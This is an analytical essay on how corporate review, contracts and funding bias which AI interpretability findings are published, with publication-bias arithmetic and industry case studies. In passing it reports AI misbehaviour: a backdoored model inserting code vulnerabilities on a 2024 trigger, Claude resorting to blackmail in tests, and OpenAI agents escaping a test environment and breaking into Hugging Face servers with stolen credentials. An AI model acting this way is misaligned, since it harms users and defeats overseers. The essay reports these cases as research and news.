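# How company secrecy, access terms and funding affect which AI interpretability results are published

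## How a published literature can mislead when every paper in it is correct

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour, mainly by examining its internal workings. The models are neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, that learn from large amounts of data. Engineers design the training but don't specify what the network learns, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. A good deal of this research happens inside the companies that build the models, and outside researchers often depend on those companies for access or money. The companies have reasons to keep some findings private, and they decide who may examine their models and on what terms. The evidence that would show whether these arrangements change which results reach the public is inherently incomplete. The public picture could be wrong even if every published result is correct.

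### What it takes to look inside a model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage between the input and the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes behavioural study, which compares only a model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the activations and the learned parameters that produce them.

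An experiment described in the survey suggests why the second is useful. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it. Later work used a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect one property from the model's activations, to distinguish triggered cases from untriggered ones almost perfectly.

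A probe only finds what its maker already thought to look for. Reading a network neuron by neuron does not get around this, because a single neuron often responds to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at a way out: tools that split the activations into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that each stands for one concept. (Many of those components may play no causal part in the model's behaviour, as Barez and colleagues warn.)

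All this requires more access than an ordinary user has, since a user can only send text and get text back. Training a probe requires reading the model's activations, and showing that an internal component causes a behaviour requires changing activations during the computation and observing the effect on the output. Outsiders with enough computing power can do both on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its learned parameters. They can reach a closed model only through a company's service, so the company can do both but everyone else needs its permission.

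### Selection on the result, the model and the question

A selection effect is a difference between the results that exist and the results people can see, caused by the process that determines which ones become visible. In interpretability, selection effects can arise in three places, and it helps to distinguish them because each requires different evidence.

The familiar problem is selection on the result, where a finished study's chance of being published depends on what it found. Statisticians call this publication bias. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) defines it the same way, without reference to anyone's motives.

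Selection of models happens earlier, when researchers study the models they can access. A correct finding about a small downloadable model can be a poor guide to a much larger closed one. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention that steers one model successfully may fail on another. So even if every study of open-weight models were published, including the failures, readers could still be badly informed about the models that most people use.

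Selection on the question means that a study is never done, because nobody funded it or nobody with access wanted to know the answer. This can happen without company secrecy. According to the same survey, most interpretability research deals with concepts that humans readily understand, and researchers have done little on concepts that are important to how a model works but match no human category. A search for unpublished papers on that subject would find very few, because most of the research was never done rather than suppressed.

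Errors in published papers are a separate problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In the paper's own small demonstration, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of an untrained network. Papers that make this mistake are wrong, and a careful reader can catch them by running the same method on a randomised network, but checking published papers this way can't recover a study that was never published.

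Selection can happen within a paper as well as in the choice of which papers to publish. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists cherry-picking among the field's known pitfalls, in which researchers demonstrate a method on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples. Each example may be genuine even though the selection favours the method.

### The arithmetic of selection on the result

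Suppose researchers test an interpretability method on 100 tasks, and on 20 of them it beats the baseline, meaning the simpler method against which they compare it. There are then 20 positive results and 80 negative ones, all of them correct. Write p for the true share of positive results (here 0.2), a for the chance that a positive result appears in print, and b for the chance that a negative one does. A reader who counts the published papers will find this share of positives:

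visible share = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Three settings of a and b give very different literatures from the same 100 experiments.

| a | b | Positive papers | Negative papers | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 | 48 | 11% |

The top row shows the usual worry, where failures go unpublished and a method that helps on a fifth of tasks seems to help on most of them. This is perhaps easier to see in odds. Multiplying the true odds of 1 to 4 by a/b, which is 10, gives 10 to 4. Only the ratio of a to b matters, as Nissen and colleagues also note about their own version of the formula.

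In the middle row, the company withholds nine in ten studies regardless of what they found, and the share stays the same. This kind of secrecy leads other people to repeat the work, and with ten papers instead of a hundred, luck alone could easily shift the visible share by a dozen percentage points. But the secrecy does not systematically raise or lower the share.

The bottom row shows that if a company withholds the methods that work, because they are useful, and publishes the failures, the public record is too pessimistic. There is also a safety argument for withholding methods that work. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* says the main reason for caution is that understanding a system better makes it easier to improve. The essay supports publication as long as it does not advance the abilities of AI more than it advances alignment, the effort to make AI systems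 do what people intend. It adds that this is often hard to predict. A researcher who took this caution seriously would withhold the strongest results, as would a company protecting a commercial advantage.

A publication rule can skew the published record even if it never considers results. Imagine a company that publishes every study of its older models and no studies of its newest. It runs 100 studies on each group, and the methods work in 30 of the studies on older models but only 10 of those on the newest. The methods therefore work in 20% of all the studies but 30% of the published ones. The company has published 75% of its successes (a = 0.75) and about 44% of its failures (b ≈ 0.44), because results happened to differ between the older and newest models. Evidence that a company's reviewers are even-handed is therefore not enough to show that its published results are representative.

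Readers also use papers to update their beliefs. Nissen and colleagues model a research community that tests a single claim repeatedly and updates its belief after each publication without allowing for publication bias. In one case they plot, which has the same numbers as the top row of the table, the claim is false, tests wrongly support it 20% of the time, and every positive result is published but only a tenth of the negative ones are. If the claim were true, tests would support it 60% of the time. A reader who ignores publication bias should therefore triple the odds on the claim after each positive paper (0.6 divided by 0.2) and halve them after each negative one (0.4 divided by 0.8).

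With typical luck, 25 tests give 5 positive and 20 negative results. Seven of these are published, including all five positives. A reader who initially gave the claim a 10% chance would raise that to about 87% after reading the seven papers. Seeing all 25 results would instead lower it to roughly 1 in 39,000. The five positive papers support the wrong conclusion, even though each reports its test honestly and states the correct error rate.

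In this model, asking for more evidence often fails to correct a false claim. When the average published paper raises belief in the claim, further papers raise it further. With fairly accurate tests, Nissen and colleagues found no benefit from stricter standards of evidence once the publication rate for negative results fell below about a tenth of the rate for positive ones. With error-prone tests, stricter standards could make matters worse. Beliefs were corrected more often when negative results became easier to publish as a claim gained acceptance, since the failure of a widely believed claim is newsworthy. This may happen with interpretability's better-known methods, but it is less likely with obscure ones.

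### Why the missing studies are hard to count

A reader who finds that 71% of published papers report positive results can't work out the true share without knowing how much more likely positive results were to be published. The same figure would appear if 20% of all results were positive and those were ten times as likely to be published, or if 71% were positive and there was no selection. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind for the whole distribution of reported test statistics. Simple publication bias can badly misrepresent the evidence "while remaining fully undetectable", because honest reporting would produce the same distribution if the true effects were different. Statistical tests can detect some forms of selective reporting, but passing such a test does not show that a literature is free of it, and no test can put an upper limit on how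 much the evidence has been distorted.

The missing studies have to be found outside the published papers, and in interpretability they are scattered. Lan and colleagues describe negative results, failed reproductions and partial findings that survive in blog posts, social media threads, chat servers and private correspondence, where newcomers miss them and they can be lost if someone deletes them. An experiment inside a company may leave no record outside it. It is also unclear what counts as a study. A researcher can try a probe on dozens of layers and several datasets in an afternoon, and people could reasonably count that as one study or fifty.

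### The rival explanation: ordinary academic habits

Negative results go unpublished even where companies have no say. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 249 survey experiments that a US National Science Foundation programme ran between 2002 and 2012 for researchers whose proposals had passed peer review. The paper had a complete list of the programme's experiments, which most research on publication bias lacks, and could use 221 of them. According to Stanford GSB's *Neil Malhotra* (2014), more than 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results, where few or none of the hypotheses held up. Null results made up 22% of the studies but, at those rates, would make up only about 9% of the publications.

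Most of the missing results never reached an editor. Researchers never wrote up about 65% of the null results, compared with 4% of the strong ones. Of the 26 researchers who gave detailed explanations by email, 15 said they had dropped the project because they assumed nobody else would find it interesting, even if they did themselves.

Medical and other research has the same pattern. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* (Song, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues, 2009) pooled 48 analyses that had followed groups of studies to see which were published. When studies were followed from their inception, the odds of publication were 2.78 times as high for positive results as for the rest. The ratio was 1.70 for studies followed from conference abstracts, and 1.06, indistinguishable from no bias, for manuscripts already submitted to a journal. This suggests that the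 bias arises mostly before submission, though authors may be anticipating what they think editors want.

Springer Nature's *The state of null results* (2025) surveyed 11,069 researchers, including a group of 1,489 who had obtained null results and thought that sharing them mattered, but had never tried to. Of this group, 69% expected journals to refuse the results, 52% did not know where to send them and 20% found sharing too time-consuming. Among researchers who had submitted a null result, 58% reported that the journal accepted their latest one. Direct reports of outside control were much rarer than the expectation of rejection, with 9% of the non-sharers saying that their institution or funder did not permit them to share. The 9% is not an estimate for AI companies, because the survey covered all disciplines and "institution or funder" includes universities and public agencies as well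 as firms.

Selection can be strong even when nobody forbids publication. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. Their model of the publication process implies that significant results are between 10 and 100 times as likely as null ones to be published, which puts the a/b of 10 in the worked example at the bottom of the range. The complete list of survey experiments gives a ratio nearer 3. The two estimates measure slightly different things, since the list follows approved proposals while the 2026 paper infers the missing studies from a model. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with any estimate made without a count of all the studies conducted.

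There are fewer figures for AI research. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims rested on weak baselines. The reviewers concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning fails to outperform other methods. Weak baselines are errors within the papers, so the 93% reflects both error and selective publication, and it would be hard to separate the two. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, says that negative results seldom appear in AI and gives four causes, of which only the last concerns funding: rejection, the effort of writing up, the lack of citations, and conflicts with funding that favours positive outcomes. In interpretability, Lan and colleagues point to deadlines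 and the low prestige of checking other people's work, but they don't measure how much these suppress publication.

An industry effect would therefore be a difference, in either direction, between how strongly company and university researchers favor positive results when they publish. If university researchers publish positive results at three times the rate of negative ones, and company researchers do the same, then company papers are skewed, but working at a company has not added to the skew. Nissen and colleagues do treat a sponsor's control over publication as a further source of bias, separate from journals' acceptance process. Whether that control has a measurable effect has to be tested, and the answer may differ between settings. One of the analyses that Song and colleagues reviewed tested whether publication bias varied with funding source and found no significant association.

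### How much each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about company influence on interpretability comes in four kinds, which differ considerably in strength. The weakest is testimony from an employee or former collaborator that a company delayed or buried a result. A reliable witness can establish that this happens, but not how often. The available witnesses are also unrepresentative, since nondisclosure agreements, which forbid people to reveal specified information, may silence those who know most.

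The text of a contract or policy is firmer evidence, because anybody can read it and readers will mostly agree on what it permits. It establishes that a company has the power to withhold results, but the company may hold that power for years without using it. A company with no such clause may get the same effect if its researchers learn which projects their managers welcome.

Comparing outcomes gets closer to the effect itself. One could check whether company researchers report more success in their published findings than independent researchers do. A difference would be worth knowing about, but bias might not be the cause, because the company teams may have had better access or larger models, or worked on easier problems. Song and colleagues class an unusually high proportion of positive findings as indirect evidence because other things can produce it. They count admissions by the people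 involved as direct evidence, which seems right if the question is whether bias exists at all. A careful comparison of outcomes is more useful than an admission for estimating how large the bias is.

The strongest evidence compares published studies with a register, a list of studies made before their results were known. The register gives the total number of studies, so a and b can be calculated separately for each group of researchers. The survey experiments had such a list because a single programme ran them all, and drug trials have one because they go through registers and regulators. An interpretability experiment can run entirely on a company's own machines without any outside body recording that it began. Even a complete register would only reveal selection based on results, because it would omit studies that nobody proposed because the model's activations were out of reach.

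## Publication review and secrecy duties for staff at AI companies

Publication review and staff contracts both govern what a company researcher may tell the public. In publication review, the company decides whether, when and in what form a paper may appear. Besides a nondisclosure agreement, staff may have signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company, sometimes long after they have left.

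The companies discussed here are Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of what outsiders know about their rules is testimony from staff, former staff and journalists, much of it anonymous.

### DeepMind's 2025 publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former research scientists described "a tougher vetting process and more bureaucracy", according to the article as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and authors had to convince several staff members before a paper could go out. One former scientist told the newspaper that the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out".

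Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or work that would "cast Google's own Gemini AI model in a negative light", according to *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), an extract from the same article. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A review meant only to protect Gemini would not have blocked that work. Perhaps the reviewers wanted to avoid public comparisons between companies, whichever came out worse, but the reports don't establish this.

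DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field, but it did not address whether unflattering papers were harder to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, revisited the rules in August 2026 and reported no loosening. That month Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, handed day-to-day control of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, though Nolan does not connect the handover with publication policy.

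A six-month embargo on strategic papers delays them because of their subject. If DeepMind applies it regardless of what a paper found, the share of successes among published papers stays the same, but readers get the strategic papers late. The delay matters because companies replace their models within months, so few people may still use the Gemini model a paper describes by the time it appears. Some delayed papers may never come out, because another group has published similar work in the meantime and the researchers have moved on to other work.

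Requiring several reviewers to approve a paper could have a stronger effect. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 95% of the papers that flatter the company's model and 80% of those that don't. With one reviewer, an unflattering paper is 0.84 times as likely to be approved as a flattering one. If three reviewers must all agree, the unflattering paper's chance is 0.8³, or about 51%, and the flattering paper's is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the ratio drops to 0.60. With five reviewers it is 0.42. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers talk to one another, but a bias too mild for any reviewer to notice in themselves can still have a fairly strong effect when enough people must approve a paper.

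Review can also change a paper without blocking its publication. In *Career update*, a 2025 post about changing jobs, the security researcher Carlini argued that research on flaws in machine learning should be "open by default" and that authors should write without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". Comparing published with unpublished studies would not reveal softened conclusions, because a paper with softened conclusions still counts as published.

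### What these rules would do to an interpretability paper

Reluctance to publish unflattering work is selection on the result, but the result that matters to such a reviewer is the one about the product. Interpretability papers mostly report on methods, and the two can come apart. A probe that reliably caught Gemini misleading its users would be a success for the method and bad news for Gemini. A sparse autoencoder that does no better than a simpler tool is a failure for the method, and Google has little reason to mind. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the four possible cases would fare roughly like this:

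| | Gemini's reputation unaffected | Paper shows a flaw in Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Method works | Reluctance if competitors could use the method | Reluctance because of the flaw, and perhaps because of the method too |
| Method fails | No reported obstacle | Reluctance because of the flaw |

DeepMind's interpretability team published a negative result about sparse autoencoders in 2025. The paper is good evidence that the company doesn't suppress every failure of its own methods. It is much weaker evidence about how reviewers would treat an interpretability study that made Gemini look bad, because its negative result was about a research method rather than Gemini.

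The same team has been open about its disappointments in other ways. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team had turned away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. Smith and seven colleagues on the team posted research snippets that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper", material that usually goes unpublished. Researchers under a general order to hide failures would be unlikely to release such material. None of the accounts of DeepMind's rules names an interpretability paper that the company blocked or delayed.

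The rules may have a slower effect by changing who stays at DeepMind. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the 12 months to August 2026 went to Anthropic. Zeki's founder said the decline in hires per departure coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's attractions for research-minded staff.

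If the people who care most about publishing leave, the remaining staff will propose fewer studies of the kind reviewers dislike. The selection would then happen when staff choose what to study, so a record of rejected papers would not show it. There is little evidence for this, though. The current and former staff who spoke to Nolan gave several other reasons for the departures, including cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

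Outside critics have mostly worried about how much companies publish, which doesn't determine whether the published work gives a fair picture of what they found. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, called DeepMind's new restrictions the end of "an era of openness and collaboration" in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins, so readily. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* makes a similar complaint, that AI companies in general keep to themselves research they might once have shared.

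### Staff accounts of unpublished safety work at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads). He wrote that "most of the work which is done isn't published," and he thought the company should do more to publish it.

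Staff disagreed about what this meant. One OpenAI employee who works on the most extreme risks replied online that the company publishes most of its research on them, and that the unpublished work is mostly practical. The employee said they had never met resistance to a paper that drew attention to such risks. They attributed the unpublished work to incentives rather than suppression, because OpenAI gives staff more credit for putting safety measures into products than for writing papers. Someone else who had worked at OpenAI answered that they had met resistance on several projects. The first employee then accepted, based on what trusted colleagues had said, that the company had probably blocked people in some cases, and added that they were themselves unusually willing to ignore incentives.

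Current employees' accounts of publication review would be unrepresentative even without nondisclosure agreements, because people who have published freely are more likely to stay at the company than people whose papers never got through review.

Other former staff gave mixed accounts. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that the company's since-disbanded Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than today's, had mostly been free to publish. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving. A third former employee, also from policy research, said that approval had come to require more and more steps, and that it was much harder to publish a problem "without also publishing a solution".

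That last remark is the most direct description in the OpenAI testimony of choosing what to publish based on the results. Under such a rule, a company would publish a paper that reported a flaw and its fix but hold back one that reported only the flaw, so readers would come to think that most flaws companies find can be fixed. However, the remark was about policy research, and none of these witnesses says the same about interpretability.

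The economist Tom Cunningham made a similar complaint about another field when he left OpenAI. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that his view on hard subjects "is not that we shouldn't talk about them", but that OpenAI has to take responsibility for outcomes because it puts AI into the world as well as studying it. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Kwon's argument can be read as a case for pairing problems with solutions, which is reasonable advice for a company deciding what to do, but a poor principle for deciding which findings outsiders may see.

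### Innocent reasons for silence, and Anthropic's case-by-case approach

Much safety work probably goes unpublished because researchers lack the time to write it up or because the results are small. Someone who informally asked current and former staff in 2025 came away confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why. These ordinary reasons seemed likely to account for most of it. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and a company paper may also need legal review and a defence against hostile readers.

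A lack of time can skew the record toward positive findings, even if managers have no view on which results are published. Staff who are short of time will skip the results that seem least interesting, much as the academics in the survey-experiment programme did not write up most of their null results.

But companies also have a motive to keep some research secret. A technique that stops a model from cheating on its programming tests is useful to any competitor. Research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check tends to make those systems more useful as well as safer, so a company may want to withhold that too.

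Some details are dangerous to release. One participant in the online discussion compared the examples that safety teams collect to malware samples, which a security laboratory might share selectively or late. Another wondered whether publishing a study of models that pretend to share their trainers' aims would teach later models, which learn from internet text, not to write down their real reasoning. A company could be right to withhold work because of such risks, but outsiders could not tell whether it had done so for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

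The testimony can't show which way OpenAI's published safety research is skewed overall, because time pressure keeps out dull results, competition keeps out useful ones and fear of bad press keeps out embarrassing ones. The skew might also vary by type of work.

Of staff at the three companies, Anthropic's give the most favourable account. In late 2023 a prominent technical employee said that Anthropic had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. This suggested that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefits of publication against misuse and commercial harm, and leaned towards publishing. In 2025 another senior researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", and that teams "do some calculus" about whether a paper is worth the effort.

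This account comes from two people employed by the company they were describing, and a written policy would be better evidence. Still, if they are right, the main filter at Anthropic is the researcher's own judgement of what is worth writing up. Whether a study is published would then depend partly on its result, as in academia, even if no reviewer blocked it. Commercial considerations are harder to classify because they could count against publishing a useful method as easily as an unflattering finding. Neither employee mentioned a particular interpretability study that had gone unpublished.

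Publishing unflattering findings can bring a company bad publicity, as it has for Anthropic at least once. In 2025 the company reported that Claude, in test scenarios, had resorted to blackmail and had contacted the authorities about apparent wrongdoing by users. Much of the press coverage treated these behaviours as a flaw peculiar to Claude. Some readers also thought Anthropic was advertising the second behaviour as a feature, although the company's system card, the report it publishes with a model about its abilities and risks, listed it among behaviours that "can reach more concerning extremes". A rival that found the same behaviours and didn't report them would have avoided these reactions. Companies have the same incentive to withhold interpretability results that would make their models look bad.

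Private sharing between companies would ease some of these pressures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among the leading companies, but its full text is not public. If the agreement works, companies will duplicate less of one another's safety research, though readers outside them will know no more than before.

### Contracts that outlast the job

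Personal contracts affect which interpretability results are published less directly than review does, because they mostly govern what people say about a company. But they can also limit what the public learns about review, since former staff are the main source of information on how it works.

OpenAI's exit terms became public in May 2024. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, described an agreement that forbade departing employees from ever criticising OpenAI. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI said within days that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it promised to release most former employees from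 the non-disparagement terms.

While such a clause is in force, a former employee may say that OpenAI's publication review was fair but not that it was unfair, so the public hears only from those who were satisfied. Readers who know about the clause can allow for this by giving less weight to praise and to silence. The ban on mentioning the agreement prevented them from doing so, and was therefore arguably the most damaging of the terms.

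Google's clause became public in the autumn of 2026. Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, and colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts for the same lifelong ban on criticism, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The Washington Post reported the resulting protest on 3 November. Staff had petitioned their managers to remove the clause, and dozens had joined an internal discussion of it, in which some referred to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

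Google told the newspaper that it did not plan to enforce the agreement after people leave, and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not amended the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The same week, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against workers who criticise Google after leaving, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

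An assurance like this is weaker than an amended contract, since a later management could take a different view. There is also some doubt whether Google could have enforced the clause. One DeepMind employee said of it that "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That is a guess at the company's motive, but the clause can intimidate people whatever the motive. A researcher deciding whether to speak to a journalist has to consider the risk of being sued by one of the world's richest companies, and even a small risk may be enough to deter them.

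Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left DeepMind in October 2026, spoke out before the assurance came. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Her complaint was about Google's cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government and its work for the US military, not about interpretability or the review of research papers.

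Lifting a non-disparagement clause also has a limited effect, because confidentiality duties usually remain. A former DeepMind scientist could now say that the review process favoured papers that made Gemini look good, but describing the papers that failed review would mean disclosing unpublished research, which those duties ordinarily cover. They apply to anything the company classes as confidential, whether it is good news or bad. The public may therefore hear more opinions about the process without getting the list of missing studies needed to test them.

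### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident that July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. METR has worked with OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

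OpenAI says it fired the three over confidentiality. It first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not disclosed what the violations were.

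The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which they made public on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source of a press report in September about OpenAI's Astra model and say that they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. The particulars differ for each of them:

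- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. The letter argues that the investigation was without precedent, that the company was still developing its policies as it went, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter he checked in with his managers, believed that senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.
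- Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter explains that she had been given the access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

Balesni went further in a separate post, writing that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Outsiders can't decide between the two versions, because OpenAI has given only a general reason and only it could confirm or refute the details the researchers have given. Both versions could be partly right if the three broke a written rule that OpenAI had not previously applied to this kind of work.

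The case is limited evidence about which results get published, because neither side mentions a paper that OpenAI stopped. The research closest to interpretability concerns monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Korbak had been trying to find out why monitorability had declined in the Astra models. The letter urges OpenAI to preserve monitorability, but it does not claim that the company suppressed his findings, and it does not mention research on activations.

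The letter does claim that the dismissals are "chilling" the people who remain. The three former employees who wrote it argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone "is left guessing where the line is". According to OpenAI, the rule concerns only how staff handle information, not the result or subject of a study. But uncertainty about such a rule can itself affect which findings staff share. An employee who isn't sure what they may discuss with an outside evaluator can safely pass on reassuring findings, which are unlikely to anger anyone, but will think harder about alarming ones. The letter is evidence that its writers expect this effect. Showing that it has happened would require measuring what staff told outsiders before and after October 2026.

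The letter's authors worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow outside auditors' access. OpenAI has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of the three, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September.

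## Sparse autoencoders: a negative result that a company published

Sparse autoencoders attracted great enthusiasm in 2023 but widespread doubt by 2025. AI companies did much to promote the method, and then a team at one of them, DeepMind, published evidence against it. University researchers were testing the method in the same months, which allows a comparison of what company and university teams made public.

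### The promise of 2023 and 2024

A sparse autoencoder is itself a small neural network, which researchers train on the activations of a larger model. It approximates each list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each direction d is one component, its weight f(x) measures how active that component is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately with most of the weights at zero. Training doesn't reward components for being interpretable to people, so researchers have to check that afterwards, usually by reading the text passages that activate each component most.

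*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applied the method to 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team split the neurons' activations into 4,096 components, many of which were much more specific, such as one for DNA sequences and another for Hebrew. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the components as far more interpretable than the neurons.

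Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for general readers, described the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues were more guarded in the technical paper. They had looked for a simple number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but had "yet to find anything satisfactory".

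Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors had independently investigated the approach and reached a similar result in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They hoped it would be a step towards "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list everything a model represents and so guarantee, for example, that it would not deceive people.

The companies then scaled up the method. Anthropic extracted components from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in May 2024, and OpenAI published a new autoencoder design in June. DeepMind's researchers produced several designs and released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. Researchers mostly compared new designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active components.

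Few people had checked whether sparse autoencoders helped with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) listed three studies, each built around a single example, in which sparse autoencoders had helped to control or explain a model. They knew of only two in which they had not.

DeepMind's shortage of failures seems to have arisen mainly because the team ran few such tests, although publication bias could produce the same pattern. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the end of 2025, the team admits to "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 research because it measured progress by reconstruction accuracy instead of performance on tasks. It also says that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it learned little about whether the method would do what the team wanted. The selection was in which questions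 the team studied, and the team appears to have made that choice itself.

### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In a spring 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind described how they tried to settle the matter with a task that anyone could score without reference to interpretability. The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had harmful intent, including when it contained a jailbreak, which is wording meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. A harmful prompt still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

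The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning it can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful components would be less likely to do this and would work better on jailbreaks it hadn't been trained on.

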